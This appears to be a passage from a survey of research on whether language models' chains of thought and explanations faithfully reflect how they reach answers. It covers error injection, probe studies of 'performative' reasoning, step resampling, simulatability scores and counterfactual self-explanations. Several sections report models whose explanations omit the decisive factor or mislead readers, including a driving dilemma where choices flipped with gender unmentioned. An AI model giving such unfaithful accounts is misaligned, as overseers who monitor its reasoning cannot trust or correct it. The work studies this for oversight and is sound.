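Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took a model's correct step-by-step answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The error might be a changed number or a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The model could carry on as if the error weren't there, correct it openly ("wait, the problem says 3, not 7"), or follow it to a wrong answer.

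The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google. GSM8K consists of maths word problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and BBH of harder reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Followed the error to a wrong answer | Corrected it openly | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
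| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often it followed the error. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where all the questions have the same format. The model followed 7.5 percent of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7 percent in global facts. Llama 3.1 8B, which was less accurate, followed more errors than Gemma on all three sets. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason at length followed far fewer on MMLU and BBH.

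The division between ignoring and correcting an error is unreliable because a language model made that judgment, and it put between 4 and 89 percent of the remaining cases in the "ignored" group depending on how its instructions were worded. The distinction matters because a model that corrects an error has used the text it was given, even though its answer doesn't change. Wrong final answers are easier to identify, but automatic scoring overcounted them on BBH. In a random sample, human annotators counted 24 percent of BBH cases as following the error, compared with 44 percent under the automatic labels. They counted 15 percent on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the trend remains but is less steep.

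Jia and Mu attribute 98.8 percent of the variation their statistical model explains to task difficulty and only 0.8 percent to the type of error. These figures probably understate the role of the error. On multistep arithmetic problems, Gemma followed 64.5 percent of changed numbers but only 18.6 percent of errors stated in words. On counting and logic tasks, changed numbers did slightly less damage than errors in words. An error seems to matter most when it enters the calculation the model is carrying out.

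*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the link with difficulty arises because models rely on their reasoning when they cannot recall the answer. Four small models were given the same exam questions in eight languages. Models have seen far less text in Yoruba than in English, so they should recall fewer facts in Yoruba, but a maths problem has to be worked out in either language.

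The researchers replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite. On knowledge questions, including clinical and medical ones, this shifted the probability of the original answer in 4 percent of cases in English and 35 percent in Yoruba. When the models had answered a question in both languages, the replacement sometimes changed the answer in only one of them. On knowledge questions, this happened 80 times in Yoruba and 9 times in English. On maths and logic questions, it happened 73 times in Yoruba and 40 times in English.

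That fits the hypothesis, but the explanation is incomplete. Within a single language, the models did not rely more on their reasoning when they were less confident in their answers, though one might expect this if they were making up for missing knowledge. The comparison also rests on fewer usable responses in Yoruba, where 35 percent were valid, than in English, where 97 percent were.

An assistant may therefore follow its reasoning closely on an unusual case and hardly at all on a routine one. Jia and Mu see a dilemma for anyone who monitors the reasoning, because the text reveals little about the answer on easy tasks, and on hard tasks the model may act on an error before anyone can intervene. The second problem is less serious if the system only advises, because the clinician can read the finished text before she refers anyone and has a chance to find a wrong step that led to the wrong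 advice.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

Jia and Mu tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tracked three things as each chain of thought grew:

- what a probe of the network's internal activity predicted the final answer would be
- what the model answered when forced to stop and choose
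- whether another language model, reading the text so far, could tell which answer the reasoning had reached.

If the probe can predict the model's answer long before a reader can, the text doesn't show how settled the answer already is. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90 percent probability to option B before DeepSeek R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

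On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, reaching 90 percent. At the 38th step, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

To compare sets of questions, the researchers measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy changed during the reasoning. A score near zero means the two improved together. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so its text lagged behind its internal state even on many hard questions.

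"Theater" may be too strong a word. The reader was told to give no answer until the text indicated one, so a gap appears whenever a model weighs the options before choosing one. A doctor who suspects the right diagnosis at once and then works through the alternatives would produce the same pattern without putting on a performance. Still, most of the text was not needed to get the answer right. Stopping DeepSeek R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence preserved 97 percent of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68 percent of the text.

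Changes of direction in the text, such as "wait" followed by a reconsideration, are a somewhat better sign that the answer is still open. They occurred in 4.5 percent of steps in ordinary MMLU responses and in 2.0 percent of steps in responses where the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout. According to the paper's abstract, such moments appear almost exclusively in responses with large internal shifts, but by these figures they were only about twice as common in ordinary responses as in the high-confidence ones. The changes in the text also did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's output.

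Boppana and colleagues explain the pattern with Grice's maxims. Training for correct answers tends to favour relevant, well-supported text, but it does little to reward the model for being brief or for stating a conclusion as soon as it reaches one.

### How much one step changes the outcome

Tests on a whole chain don't show which of its steps made a difference. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures this by letting the model finish the same response many times from different points. Let *s* be the question and all the reasoning so far, and let *a* be the next step. *V*(*s*) is the chance that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the chance if it continues after *a*. The *advantage* of the step is

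*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

The researchers estimated the model's chance of reaching its final answer before and after each step, using 50 continuations each time. In one response to a competition geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Its chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct, stayed the same, so the step had an advantage of zero. Later, it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to find a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent, an advantage of 0.42. Both sentences look like the same kind of self-check, and a reader couldn't tell from their wording that only the second affected the chance of reaching the answer.

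Estimates from fifty continuations are noisy. In the worst case, a single comparison can reliably detect only a change of about 0.28 or more, and each of the hundreds of steps in a long response could produce a false positive. The researchers therefore pooled neighbouring steps, treating the chance as constant until there was evidence of a jump. They called a step *consequential* if it was at least 95 percent likely that the jump exceeded 0.1 and they could locate the jump at that step alone. When they split the continuations in half, 97 to 99 percent of the steps found in one half replicated in the other.

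Consequential steps were rare. In maths responses from Qwen3 1.7B, a small model that can reason briefly or at length, they made up 1.8 percent of steps in the brief mode and even fewer in the long one. This is probably an undercount because the definition is strict. In simulations, the method found only about half of all jumps of 0.15, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of the large jumps because they couldn't tie them to one step. The method also handles gradual changes poorly, since it can attribute a change to one step when several made it together. One consequential step is enough for a response's reasoning to matter, and nearly every response to the hardest competition problems had at least one.

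In correct responses, expressions of doubt were among the steps that most often affected the answer. In wrong responses, the step most likely to affect it was the one that stated the final answer. The brief mode apparently often ended with a wrong answer that the earlier steps had not led to.

### What a cue does to the steps

The researchers combined this measure with a cue test. They gave 100 online posts to Qwen3 1.7B. In each post, someone asked whether they had behaved badly, and readers had overwhelmingly said yes. The cue was a sentence saying that an expert thought the post's author was not in the wrong. When the cue was added, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 percent, and the share of answers agreeing with the expert rose from 37 to 95 percent.

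In one example, the chance of the cued answer was close to 100 percent throughout. The model still wrote several paragraphs weighing the author's conduct, but none of them changed the answer it would reach. In such a response, even a sentence mentioning the expert could affect the answer no more than other sentences, because the cue had already had its effect when the model read the prompt. A response can therefore pass the cue test because it mentions the cue's influence, even if the rest of its argument had no effect on the answer. The drop also appeared when the researchers left out posts where the model had agreed with the expert without the cue. However, these results come from one small model and one kind of cue.

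### Necessary steps with no advantage

A step can have an advantage of zero and still be *logically necessary*. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives the example of a strong model evaluating the logical expression "(true and false) or false". The model has to work out that the part in brackets is false, and if it wrote "true" there, it might get the wrong result. But it almost always gets that part right, so its chance of success is already close to 100 percent before it writes the step, and writing it does not change the expected outcome.

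In another of the paper's results, the share of Qwen3 1.7B's responses that were likely to be correct from the first step to the last rose from 24 to 61 percent with long reasoning switched on. The paper takes this to mean that more problems were effectively solved before the response began. But the chance of a correct answer at the first step depends on everything the model will go on to write, so it would also be high if the model had no information about the answer at the start but reliably worked it out. Forced answering, unlike advantage, can distinguish these two cases because it removes the later reasoning.

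### Comparing a step with what might have replaced it

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, also resampled reasoning, sentence by sentence, using 100 continuations at each point. Their model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, and they studied 20 responses to ten hard maths problems. They compared the answers that follow a sentence *S* with the answers the model gives when it writes a new sentence *T* in its place:

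resampling importance = *D*(*P*(answer with *T*) ‖ *P*(answer with *S*))

Here *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare answers before and after a change of concept. Because *T* is often a rewording of *S*, they also defined *counterfactual importance*, which uses only continuations where *T* differs in meaning from *S*.

An invented case shows how far the measures can diverge. The assistant in the clinic has listed the patient's symptoms. In 90 percent of continuations, it next writes that a 58-year-old man needs heart tests, and 95 percent of those continuations end in a referral. In the other 10 percent, it writes something quite different, and only 20 percent of those end in a referral. Before the assistant writes this next sentence, the chance of a referral is therefore 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.20 = 0.875.

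| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.95 − 0.875 | 0.075 |
| Resampling importance | 0.875 with 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Counterfactual importance | 0.20 with 0.95 | 1.91 |

The sentence would not count as consequential, because its advantage is below 0.1. But its counterfactual importance is high, because the assistant would usually have decided otherwise without it. The clinician would probably want to know about this sentence, since it contains the factor the recommendation depends on. Advantage would be more useful if she wanted to know at what point an unusual case was decided.

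*Legibility is Not Interpretability* makes two objections to the measures of Bogdan and colleagues. First, the divergence shows that the answers changed but not whether they moved towards the final answer, and it can rise because of shifts among irrelevant answers. Second, counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing. In the invented case, only about 10 of 100 continuations would contain a different sentence, and an even more predictable step might have none.

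Both resampling methods can detect the effect of a plan before the model carries it out, which forcing an immediate answer can miss. Bogdan and colleagues show this with a problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. In its 13th sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and resampling showed that its chance of getting the right answer rose sharply. Forced answering missed this because the model hadn't yet done the calculation. Across all the responses, forced answering ranked calculations as the most important sentences, while counterfactual importance gave higher scores to plans and expressions of doubt.

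Resampling can also understate a sentence's importance. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that reasoning models often bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later. If the assistant leaves out the patient's age at one point but mentions it soon after, the recommendation won't change, and the age will look unimportant. The paper therefore proposes a measure that compares the original with continuations in which the idea never appears.

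### Finding the important steps by reading

All these measures need many continuations of the same response, which a clinician doesn't have. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tested whether language models could find the consequential steps by reading the text. Its score is roughly the share of flagged steps that are consequential, averaged over stricter and looser flagging. Random flagging would score about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6 because the measured advantages are noisy.

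The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 0.065. The researchers then trained models called *critics* on thousands of measured steps. The critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with a wrong final answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct responses. Of the 0.5 percent of steps that they ranked highest in correct responses, only 8 to 16 percent were consequential, compared with 55 to 60 percent in wrong ones.

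Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which a critic can learn to spot without understanding the argument. An obvious mistake may also be easier to see than the remark that led to a correct solution. The critics were all fairly small models, and a stronger one might do better. But the larger critics did hardly better than the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters, so much of the information about which steps mattered may not be in the text.

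## Does the explanation predict what the system will do on other inputs?

If an explanation lets a clinician predict how the assistant will handle other patients' cases, she can manage without knowing which step of its reasoning decided a referral. Simulatability tests measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the system's answers to changed inputs, by comparing the observer's accuracy with and without it.

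### Choosing what the observer has to predict

The observer has to predict the answer to a different input because an explanation can give away the answer to the original one. "He should have heart tests because his pain comes on when he climbs stairs" tells the reader that the assistant recommended a referral, whether or not the reason is true. Hase and colleagues (2020) call this problem leakage in their paper *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Mayne and colleagues adopt their measure of *simulatability gain*, which is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Without the subtraction, an explanation could get credit for an observer's 80 percent accuracy even if the observer would have been just as accurate without it.

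Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested large language models with follow-up questions written by other language models. They measured how accurately observers predicted the model's answers only when the observers had the explanation, so the scores don't show how much the explanation helped. They also gave an example of a bad follow-up question, which Mayne and colleagues repeat. A model's answer is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation correctly shows that the model compares weights, but the observer also has to know the weight the model would give for a dollar bill. If the observer gets that weight wrong, the error is one of general knowledge, and the explanation may still be faithful.

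Other follow-ups fail because they describe something impossible or very rare. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method of *Walk the Talk?* to their own data, it turned an employee earning less than $3,000 a month into an executive, and it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Changing one concept at a time also can't show how factors combine. The assistant in the clinic might count pain on exertion only in patients under 50, and no single change to the record of a 58-year-old man would reveal that.

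### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues therefore took most of their changed inputs from existing records in six datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income and bank marketing. They turned each record into a short description with a yes/no question and paired it with a counterfactual, which was another record in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. A program generated a seventh set, of dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs from each of the seven sets.

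They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Each model answered the original question and explained its answer. Five language models then acted as predictors. A predictor saw the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicted the model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

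NSG = (*A*(with) − *A*(without)) / (1 − *A*(without))

where *A*(with) and *A*(without) are the predictors' average accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33. In 100 predictions, the number of errors falls from 30 to 20, so a third of them disappear. This is a net figure. The explanations might have corrected 10 errors and caused none, or corrected 18 and caused 8.

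An NSG of 1 means the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means predictors do better without them. Dividing by the room for improvement makes it easier to compare models that differ in how predictable they are without explanations, but it magnifies noise when that room is small. One extra correct prediction in 100 adds about 0.03 to NSG if baseline accuracy is 0.70, and 0.20 if it is 0.95.

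### How much the explanations helped

Explanations improved the average prediction for all 18 models, with NSG between 11 and 37 percent. The table shows eight of these models, and its last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
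| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models did worst, but above a modest size, scores did not clearly rise or fall with size. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored highest, at 36.5 percent. Having the model reason more raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score slightly and made no difference for GPT-5.2.

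These scores don't measure whether the answers were right. On the heart disease records, no model was correct more than about 61 percent of the time, not much better than tossing a coin. A clinician could learn from an explanation exactly how such a model decides and conclude that she should ignore the model.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. NSG was 42.8 percent on the diabetes records and 6.0 percent on the self-driving dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30.4 percent on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made the predictions worse.

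Each model also rated its confidence, which for the commercial models was a fairly good guide to how useful the explanation would be. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points when it reported high confidence and by 2.9 points when it reported low confidence. But confidence was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Across all 18 models, high-confidence answers were correct 57 percent of the time and low-confidence answers 68 percent, although the models seldom reported low confidence.

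### Would anyone's explanation have done as well?

An explanation might help a predictor without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. Without explanations, the predictors often predicted that the model's answer would change when it didn't. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, made this error in 35.4 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to 18.2 percent. Mayne and colleagues see this as explanations correcting the predictors' errors. But strong arguments for the original answer could also make a predictor less likely to predict a change, even if the stated reasons were false.

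To check for this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, where NSG was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with explanations from other families. It was smallest for Gemma 3, where the figures were 35.0 and 33.2 percent.

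One case shows how a model's own explanation can help people predict its answer to a changed input. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman with a bachelor's degree, a low salary and less than three years at her company would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time there, while Claude's cited low pay in an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. When her record was changed to show a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' new predictions right when they read the explanation from the model they were predicting, and got both wrong when they read the other model's explanation.

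The advantage of the model's own explanation is real but small. By these figures, an outsider's explanation delivered between 88 and 95 percent of the same gain, so most of the gain is no more evidence of self-knowledge than the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave. Outsiders may do well here because the models use many of the same criteria. An accurate explanation is equally useful to a clinician who wants to predict the assistant, whether it comes from the assistant or an outsider.

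The score also depends on which model makes the predictions. With Qwen 3 32B as the predictor, accuracy rose from 65.0 to 76.9 percent, while with Gemini 3 Flash it rose from 79.4 to 84.2. Applying the formula to these averages gives an NSG of about 34 percent for the weaker predictor and 23 percent for the stronger one. The ranking of the 18 models was largely the same across predictors, so NSG is more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how much an explanation reveals in absolute terms.

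### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors get the new answer wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. The label may be too harsh for some of these explanations, because it doesn't require that any predictor was right before reading them, and some cases may just be hard to predict.

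The clearest example is a self-driving dilemma in which a car's brakes have failed. The car can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Its explanation never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and also justified the first by a principle against actively causing harm.

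Each model answered each version only once, so a model with no real preference could have switched by chance. Two models switched in the same direction, which makes chance less likely but doesn't rule it out. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because both options led to five deaths. That explanation may have been honest, but NSG can't measure that, because the predictor has to name one answer and the researchers check it against a single response.

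However, inconsistency does not account for most of the errors. The researchers had two models answer the changed questions many times and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always knew the model's most common answer. For Qwen 3 32B, this predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent using the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 percent. So the explanations leave out a good deal of stable behavior that could, in principle, be predicted.

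Hidden social bias doesn't seem to be the main cause either. On the income records, explanations were more likely to mislead when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex, race or age did. In the breast cancer data, a change in whether the patient had received radiation therapy raised the rate of highly misleading explanations by 83 percent. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to a task.

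Bias in a single prediction can still matter to someone whose loan depends on it, whatever the average rate over thousands of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave her managerial job as the dominant reason. It predicted that a divorced Black woman with the same job, age and education earned less. The explanation mentioned the pay gap between men and women but neither race nor marital status.

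### When people make the predictions

All the predictors in that study were language models, but operators are people. Hong and Roth also used language models to compare chains of thought with post-hoc explanations, but they ran a smaller study with 28 human volunteers as well. The participants saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They rated how confident they were that they could predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, then guessed it. In a second phase, they did the same while also seeing GPT-4's explanation.

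Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634.

Each phase had about 700 predictions, so the gain with explanations amounts to about 15 more correct ones. Treating the predictions as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the change that runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 7. This range is only a rough guide, because 28 people made all the predictions, so they aren't independent. We can't tell from the study whether explanations helped people a little or not at all, but it's unlikely that they helped people as much as they helped the language models, whose average gains were between 15 and 32 points.

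The rise in confidence is too large to dismiss as noise, but the explanations may not be the only cause. Participants always saw the explanations in the second phase, when they were more used to the task. They were university students, most of whom used language models often, and they were predicting a model that is now very old. Clinicians judging a current system might react differently. Still, a clinician who becomes much more confident about what the assistant will do, without getting better at predicting it, is arguably worse off.

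The participants' written reasons show how an explanation can help or mislead. One explanation said that free school lunches went to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict correctly that GPT-4 would not say lunch was guaranteed for most. Another said that buying a Boeing 737 depended on "all conditions" being right, but the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not discussed, so the participant could only guess. A third explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led the participant to predict wrongly that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

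The kind of follow-up question affected people's accuracy more than the explanation did. When the question only added a supporting fact, people were right 76 percent of the time without the explanation and 82 percent with it. When the question reversed an assumption behind the original one, they were right 36 percent of the time without the explanation and 40 percent with it, both worse than random guessing.

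Part of the gap between people and language models comes from the scoring. Participants had to guess when unsure, while language models could decline to answer, which Hong and Roth counted as wrong. In one typical comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written. With a chain of thought, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.807, but much of that gain came from attempting more questions, 91 percent instead of 57. On the questions it did attempt, accuracy rose only from 0.843 to 0.882. If coin tosses had decided the questions it declined, the overall gain would have been about 0.16 instead of 0.33.

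When people and the language model judge answered the same yes-or-no questions, they agreed only about 60 percent of the time. This is a reason for caution about every result that uses a language model in place of a human reader, including the NSG scores.

### Which kind of explanation helps most

Some explanations of a model's output come from a program rather than a language model. The program alters parts of the input and measures how much each part affects the output, which produces a *feature attribution*. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small open-weight models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They turned feature attributions into sentences and compared them with the models' own explanations. GPT-5 mini then predicted how each model would answer a second question about the same passage, or that it would decline to answer. The table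 shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The model's post-hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The attribution, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
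| The most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

A stiff sentence that began "The model mainly relies on" and quoted the passage helped the predictor far more than the model's own fluent justification. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the attribution in smoother prose, nearly all the benefit disappeared, possibly because the predictor needed the exact wording. A more plausible explanation can therefore be less useful, even when nobody is trying to mislead.

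The strong result for chains of thought is harder to interpret. When GPT-5 mini used Llama's chains of thought to predict the other two models' answers, they still added 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of what they added for Llama. A chain of thought can reveal a lot about the passage, which helps predict how any competent reader would answer. In one of the paper's examples, the passage describes an Office of Western Medicine, and the follow-up asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage never mentions an Eastern office, so the predictor correctly predicted that the model would not answer. That information is useful, but it is more about the passage than about the model's criteria.

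Other studies rank the same kinds of explanation differently. Hong and Roth's earlier experiment found little difference between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanation in the final response was a better guide to the model's behavior than the reasoning trace. The explanation averaged 135 words and the trace 722, and the model had been asked to name the factors that mattered. A short list of factors suits a patient record with a dozen features, while a question about a passage may require the details in a chain of thought. This evidence doesn't establish which kind of explanation generally makes a system more predictable.

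### Explanations that name the change

An explanation can also state the prediction directly, which makes it a *counterfactual self-explanation*. For example, the assistant in the clinic might write that it would not have recommended a referral if the patient had been 41. A tester can check this claim by changing the age and running the assistant again, so no predictor has to interpret the explanation.

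Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, adapted a three-step version of this test from Madsen and colleagues (2024). First, the model classifies a text, for example by calling a film review negative. Second, it has to edit the review as little as possible until it would call it positive. In the paper's example, "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Third, the model classifies the edited text without being told where it came from. The score is the *flip rate*, the share of edits that change the model's answer as intended. Kalyvas and colleagues also list Randl and colleagues (2025) among earlier studies of whether such explanations match a model's behaviour.

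The researchers tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On film reviews, the flip rate rose from 4 percent for the smallest Llama model to 89 percent for the largest, and from 12 to 87 percent for Qwen. On the sentence task, the largest models reached 89 and 94 percent. The rate rose about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, though the largest models have little room left to improve.

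A failed edit is strong evidence against an explanation because it shows that the model made a specific, false claim about itself. A successful edit is weaker evidence in favor, because anyone can turn a bad review into a good one by replacing "dull" with "engaging", without knowing anything about the model that will process it. A high flip rate may therefore show only that large models are good at editing. Kalyvas and colleagues did not test whether another model's edits would have worked equally well, although Mayne and colleagues ran the equivalent test for explanations.

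A successful edit may also be larger than it needed to be. The researchers measured how close each edited text stayed to the original, but not whether a smaller change would have been enough. In the clinic, "not at 41" would be true even if the assistant's recommendation changed at 57. The clinician would learn that age matters, but not what the assistant would recommend for a man of 50.

The way the researchers asked for the edit also affected the results. In one version, the model first had to list the words that had decided its answer and then change only those. This usually moved the edits closer to the words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but it did not reliably make the edits better at changing the model's answer. For Qwen 2.5 32B on film reviews, the share of changes that fell on the marked evidence rose from 43 to 60 percent. The flip rate fell from 92 to 82 percent,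 so the edits were less accurate about the model even though they looked more sensible to a person.

### Does the explanation leave anything out?

NSG rises with any improvement in prediction, so an explanation can score well and still omit a decisive factor. A stricter standard, *sufficiency*, requires the explanation to contain enough information to account for the output. The usual test for feature attributions is to keep the cited features fixed, vary everything else, and check whether the output stays the same.

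Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, extended this idea to explanations in ordinary language and proved that whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on which inputs one considers possible. Suppose the assistant refers every patient over 50 who has pain on exertion, and no younger patients. In a clinic whose patients are all over 50, "his pain comes on when he climbs stairs" is enough to establish that he will be referred. In a student health centre it isn't, because it leaves out his age.

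A tester therefore has to say which inputs count, and free text has no obvious list of them. Nguyen and colleagues propose giving the model its own explanation and having it write other inputs that would fit. Their measure, *SCSuff* (self-consistent sufficiency), uses information theory to score whether the explanation accounts for the model's outputs across those inputs. If the assistant read its sentence about the stairs and produced records of patients aged 30 to 70, it would refer some and not others, which would expose age as the missing factor. This has an advantage over planting a cue, because nobody would have to suspect age beforehand.

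Nguyen and colleagues report that explanations were generally insufficient, and that the scores were only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy. SCSuff agreed with tests that deliberately change a chosen factor wherever the two could be compared. The general insufficiency of explanations is compatible with the more favourable results on NSG, because an explanation that removes a third of a predictor's errors still leaves two-thirds of them. The highest and lowest scores could also be predicted from the network's internal state at the last token, which might eventually allow a system to flag its own incomplete explanations.

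However, SCSuff depends on which examples the model generates. If the assistant writes records only of men of about 60 when it generates patients with pain on exertion, every record will lead to a referral, and its explanation will pass. The clinician would discover the omission only when the 41-year-old patient came in.

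## Do the tests of faithfulness agree, and what do they measure?

Suppose the assistant in the clinic writes "He is 58, so narrowed arteries are likely" before it recommends heart tests. When a tester changes the age in the record to 41, the assistant no longer recommends a referral. The explanation names the feature that made the difference, so it passes the counterfactual tests. It also lets the clinician predict what the assistant will recommend for the younger man, so it passes a simulatability test. The tester then restores the age, deletes the sentence from the reasoning and asks for an immediate answer. The assistant still recommends heart tests because the age in the record is enough, so the same sentence counts as unfaithful under this test.

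Published tests of faithfulness disagree widely on real explanations. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, 1 percent of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed a cue test and 65 percent passed the test with inserted words.

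GPT-2's results show how arbitrary a verdict can be. On the same task, this much weaker model scored 100 percent when testers added a cue or paraphrased its reasoning, and 0 percent when they cut the reasoning short, replaced it with dots or added mistakes. Its answers hardly changed in any of the tests, but an unchanged answer counts as a sign of faithfulness in the first two and of unfaithfulness in the other three.

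The choice of test also matters to people who use the scores. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked models' explanations by two faithfulness metrics and put the top-ranked ones into prompts as worked examples. The two metrics often ranked different explanations highest. Choosing explanations by faithfulness improved accuracy slightly on average, but could lower it, depending on the metric, the task and the model. These explanations justified correct answers to questions the model had originally got wrong, so it isn't obvious which decision they could have been faithful to.

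### Consistency between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests all measure *self-consistency* rather than faithfulness. A tester changes some text and checks whether the new output fits the old one, without looking at how the network produced either. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. An answer and its explanation could agree even if the network used quite different parts of itself to produce each. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, likewise treats cue tests and edits to the reasoning as forms of self-consistency.

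The argument correctly describes what testers observe but understates what they can conclude. A counterfactual test can identify a cause of the answer without looking inside the network. However, testers can't tell from the outputs whether the network used that cause to write its explanation or just produced a textbook reason.

To get closer to the network's processing, Parcalabescu and Frank compare which parts of the input the model used for the answer and for the explanation. They measure this with *Shapley values*, a way of dividing the credit for a result among everything that contributed to it. For each token *j* of the input,

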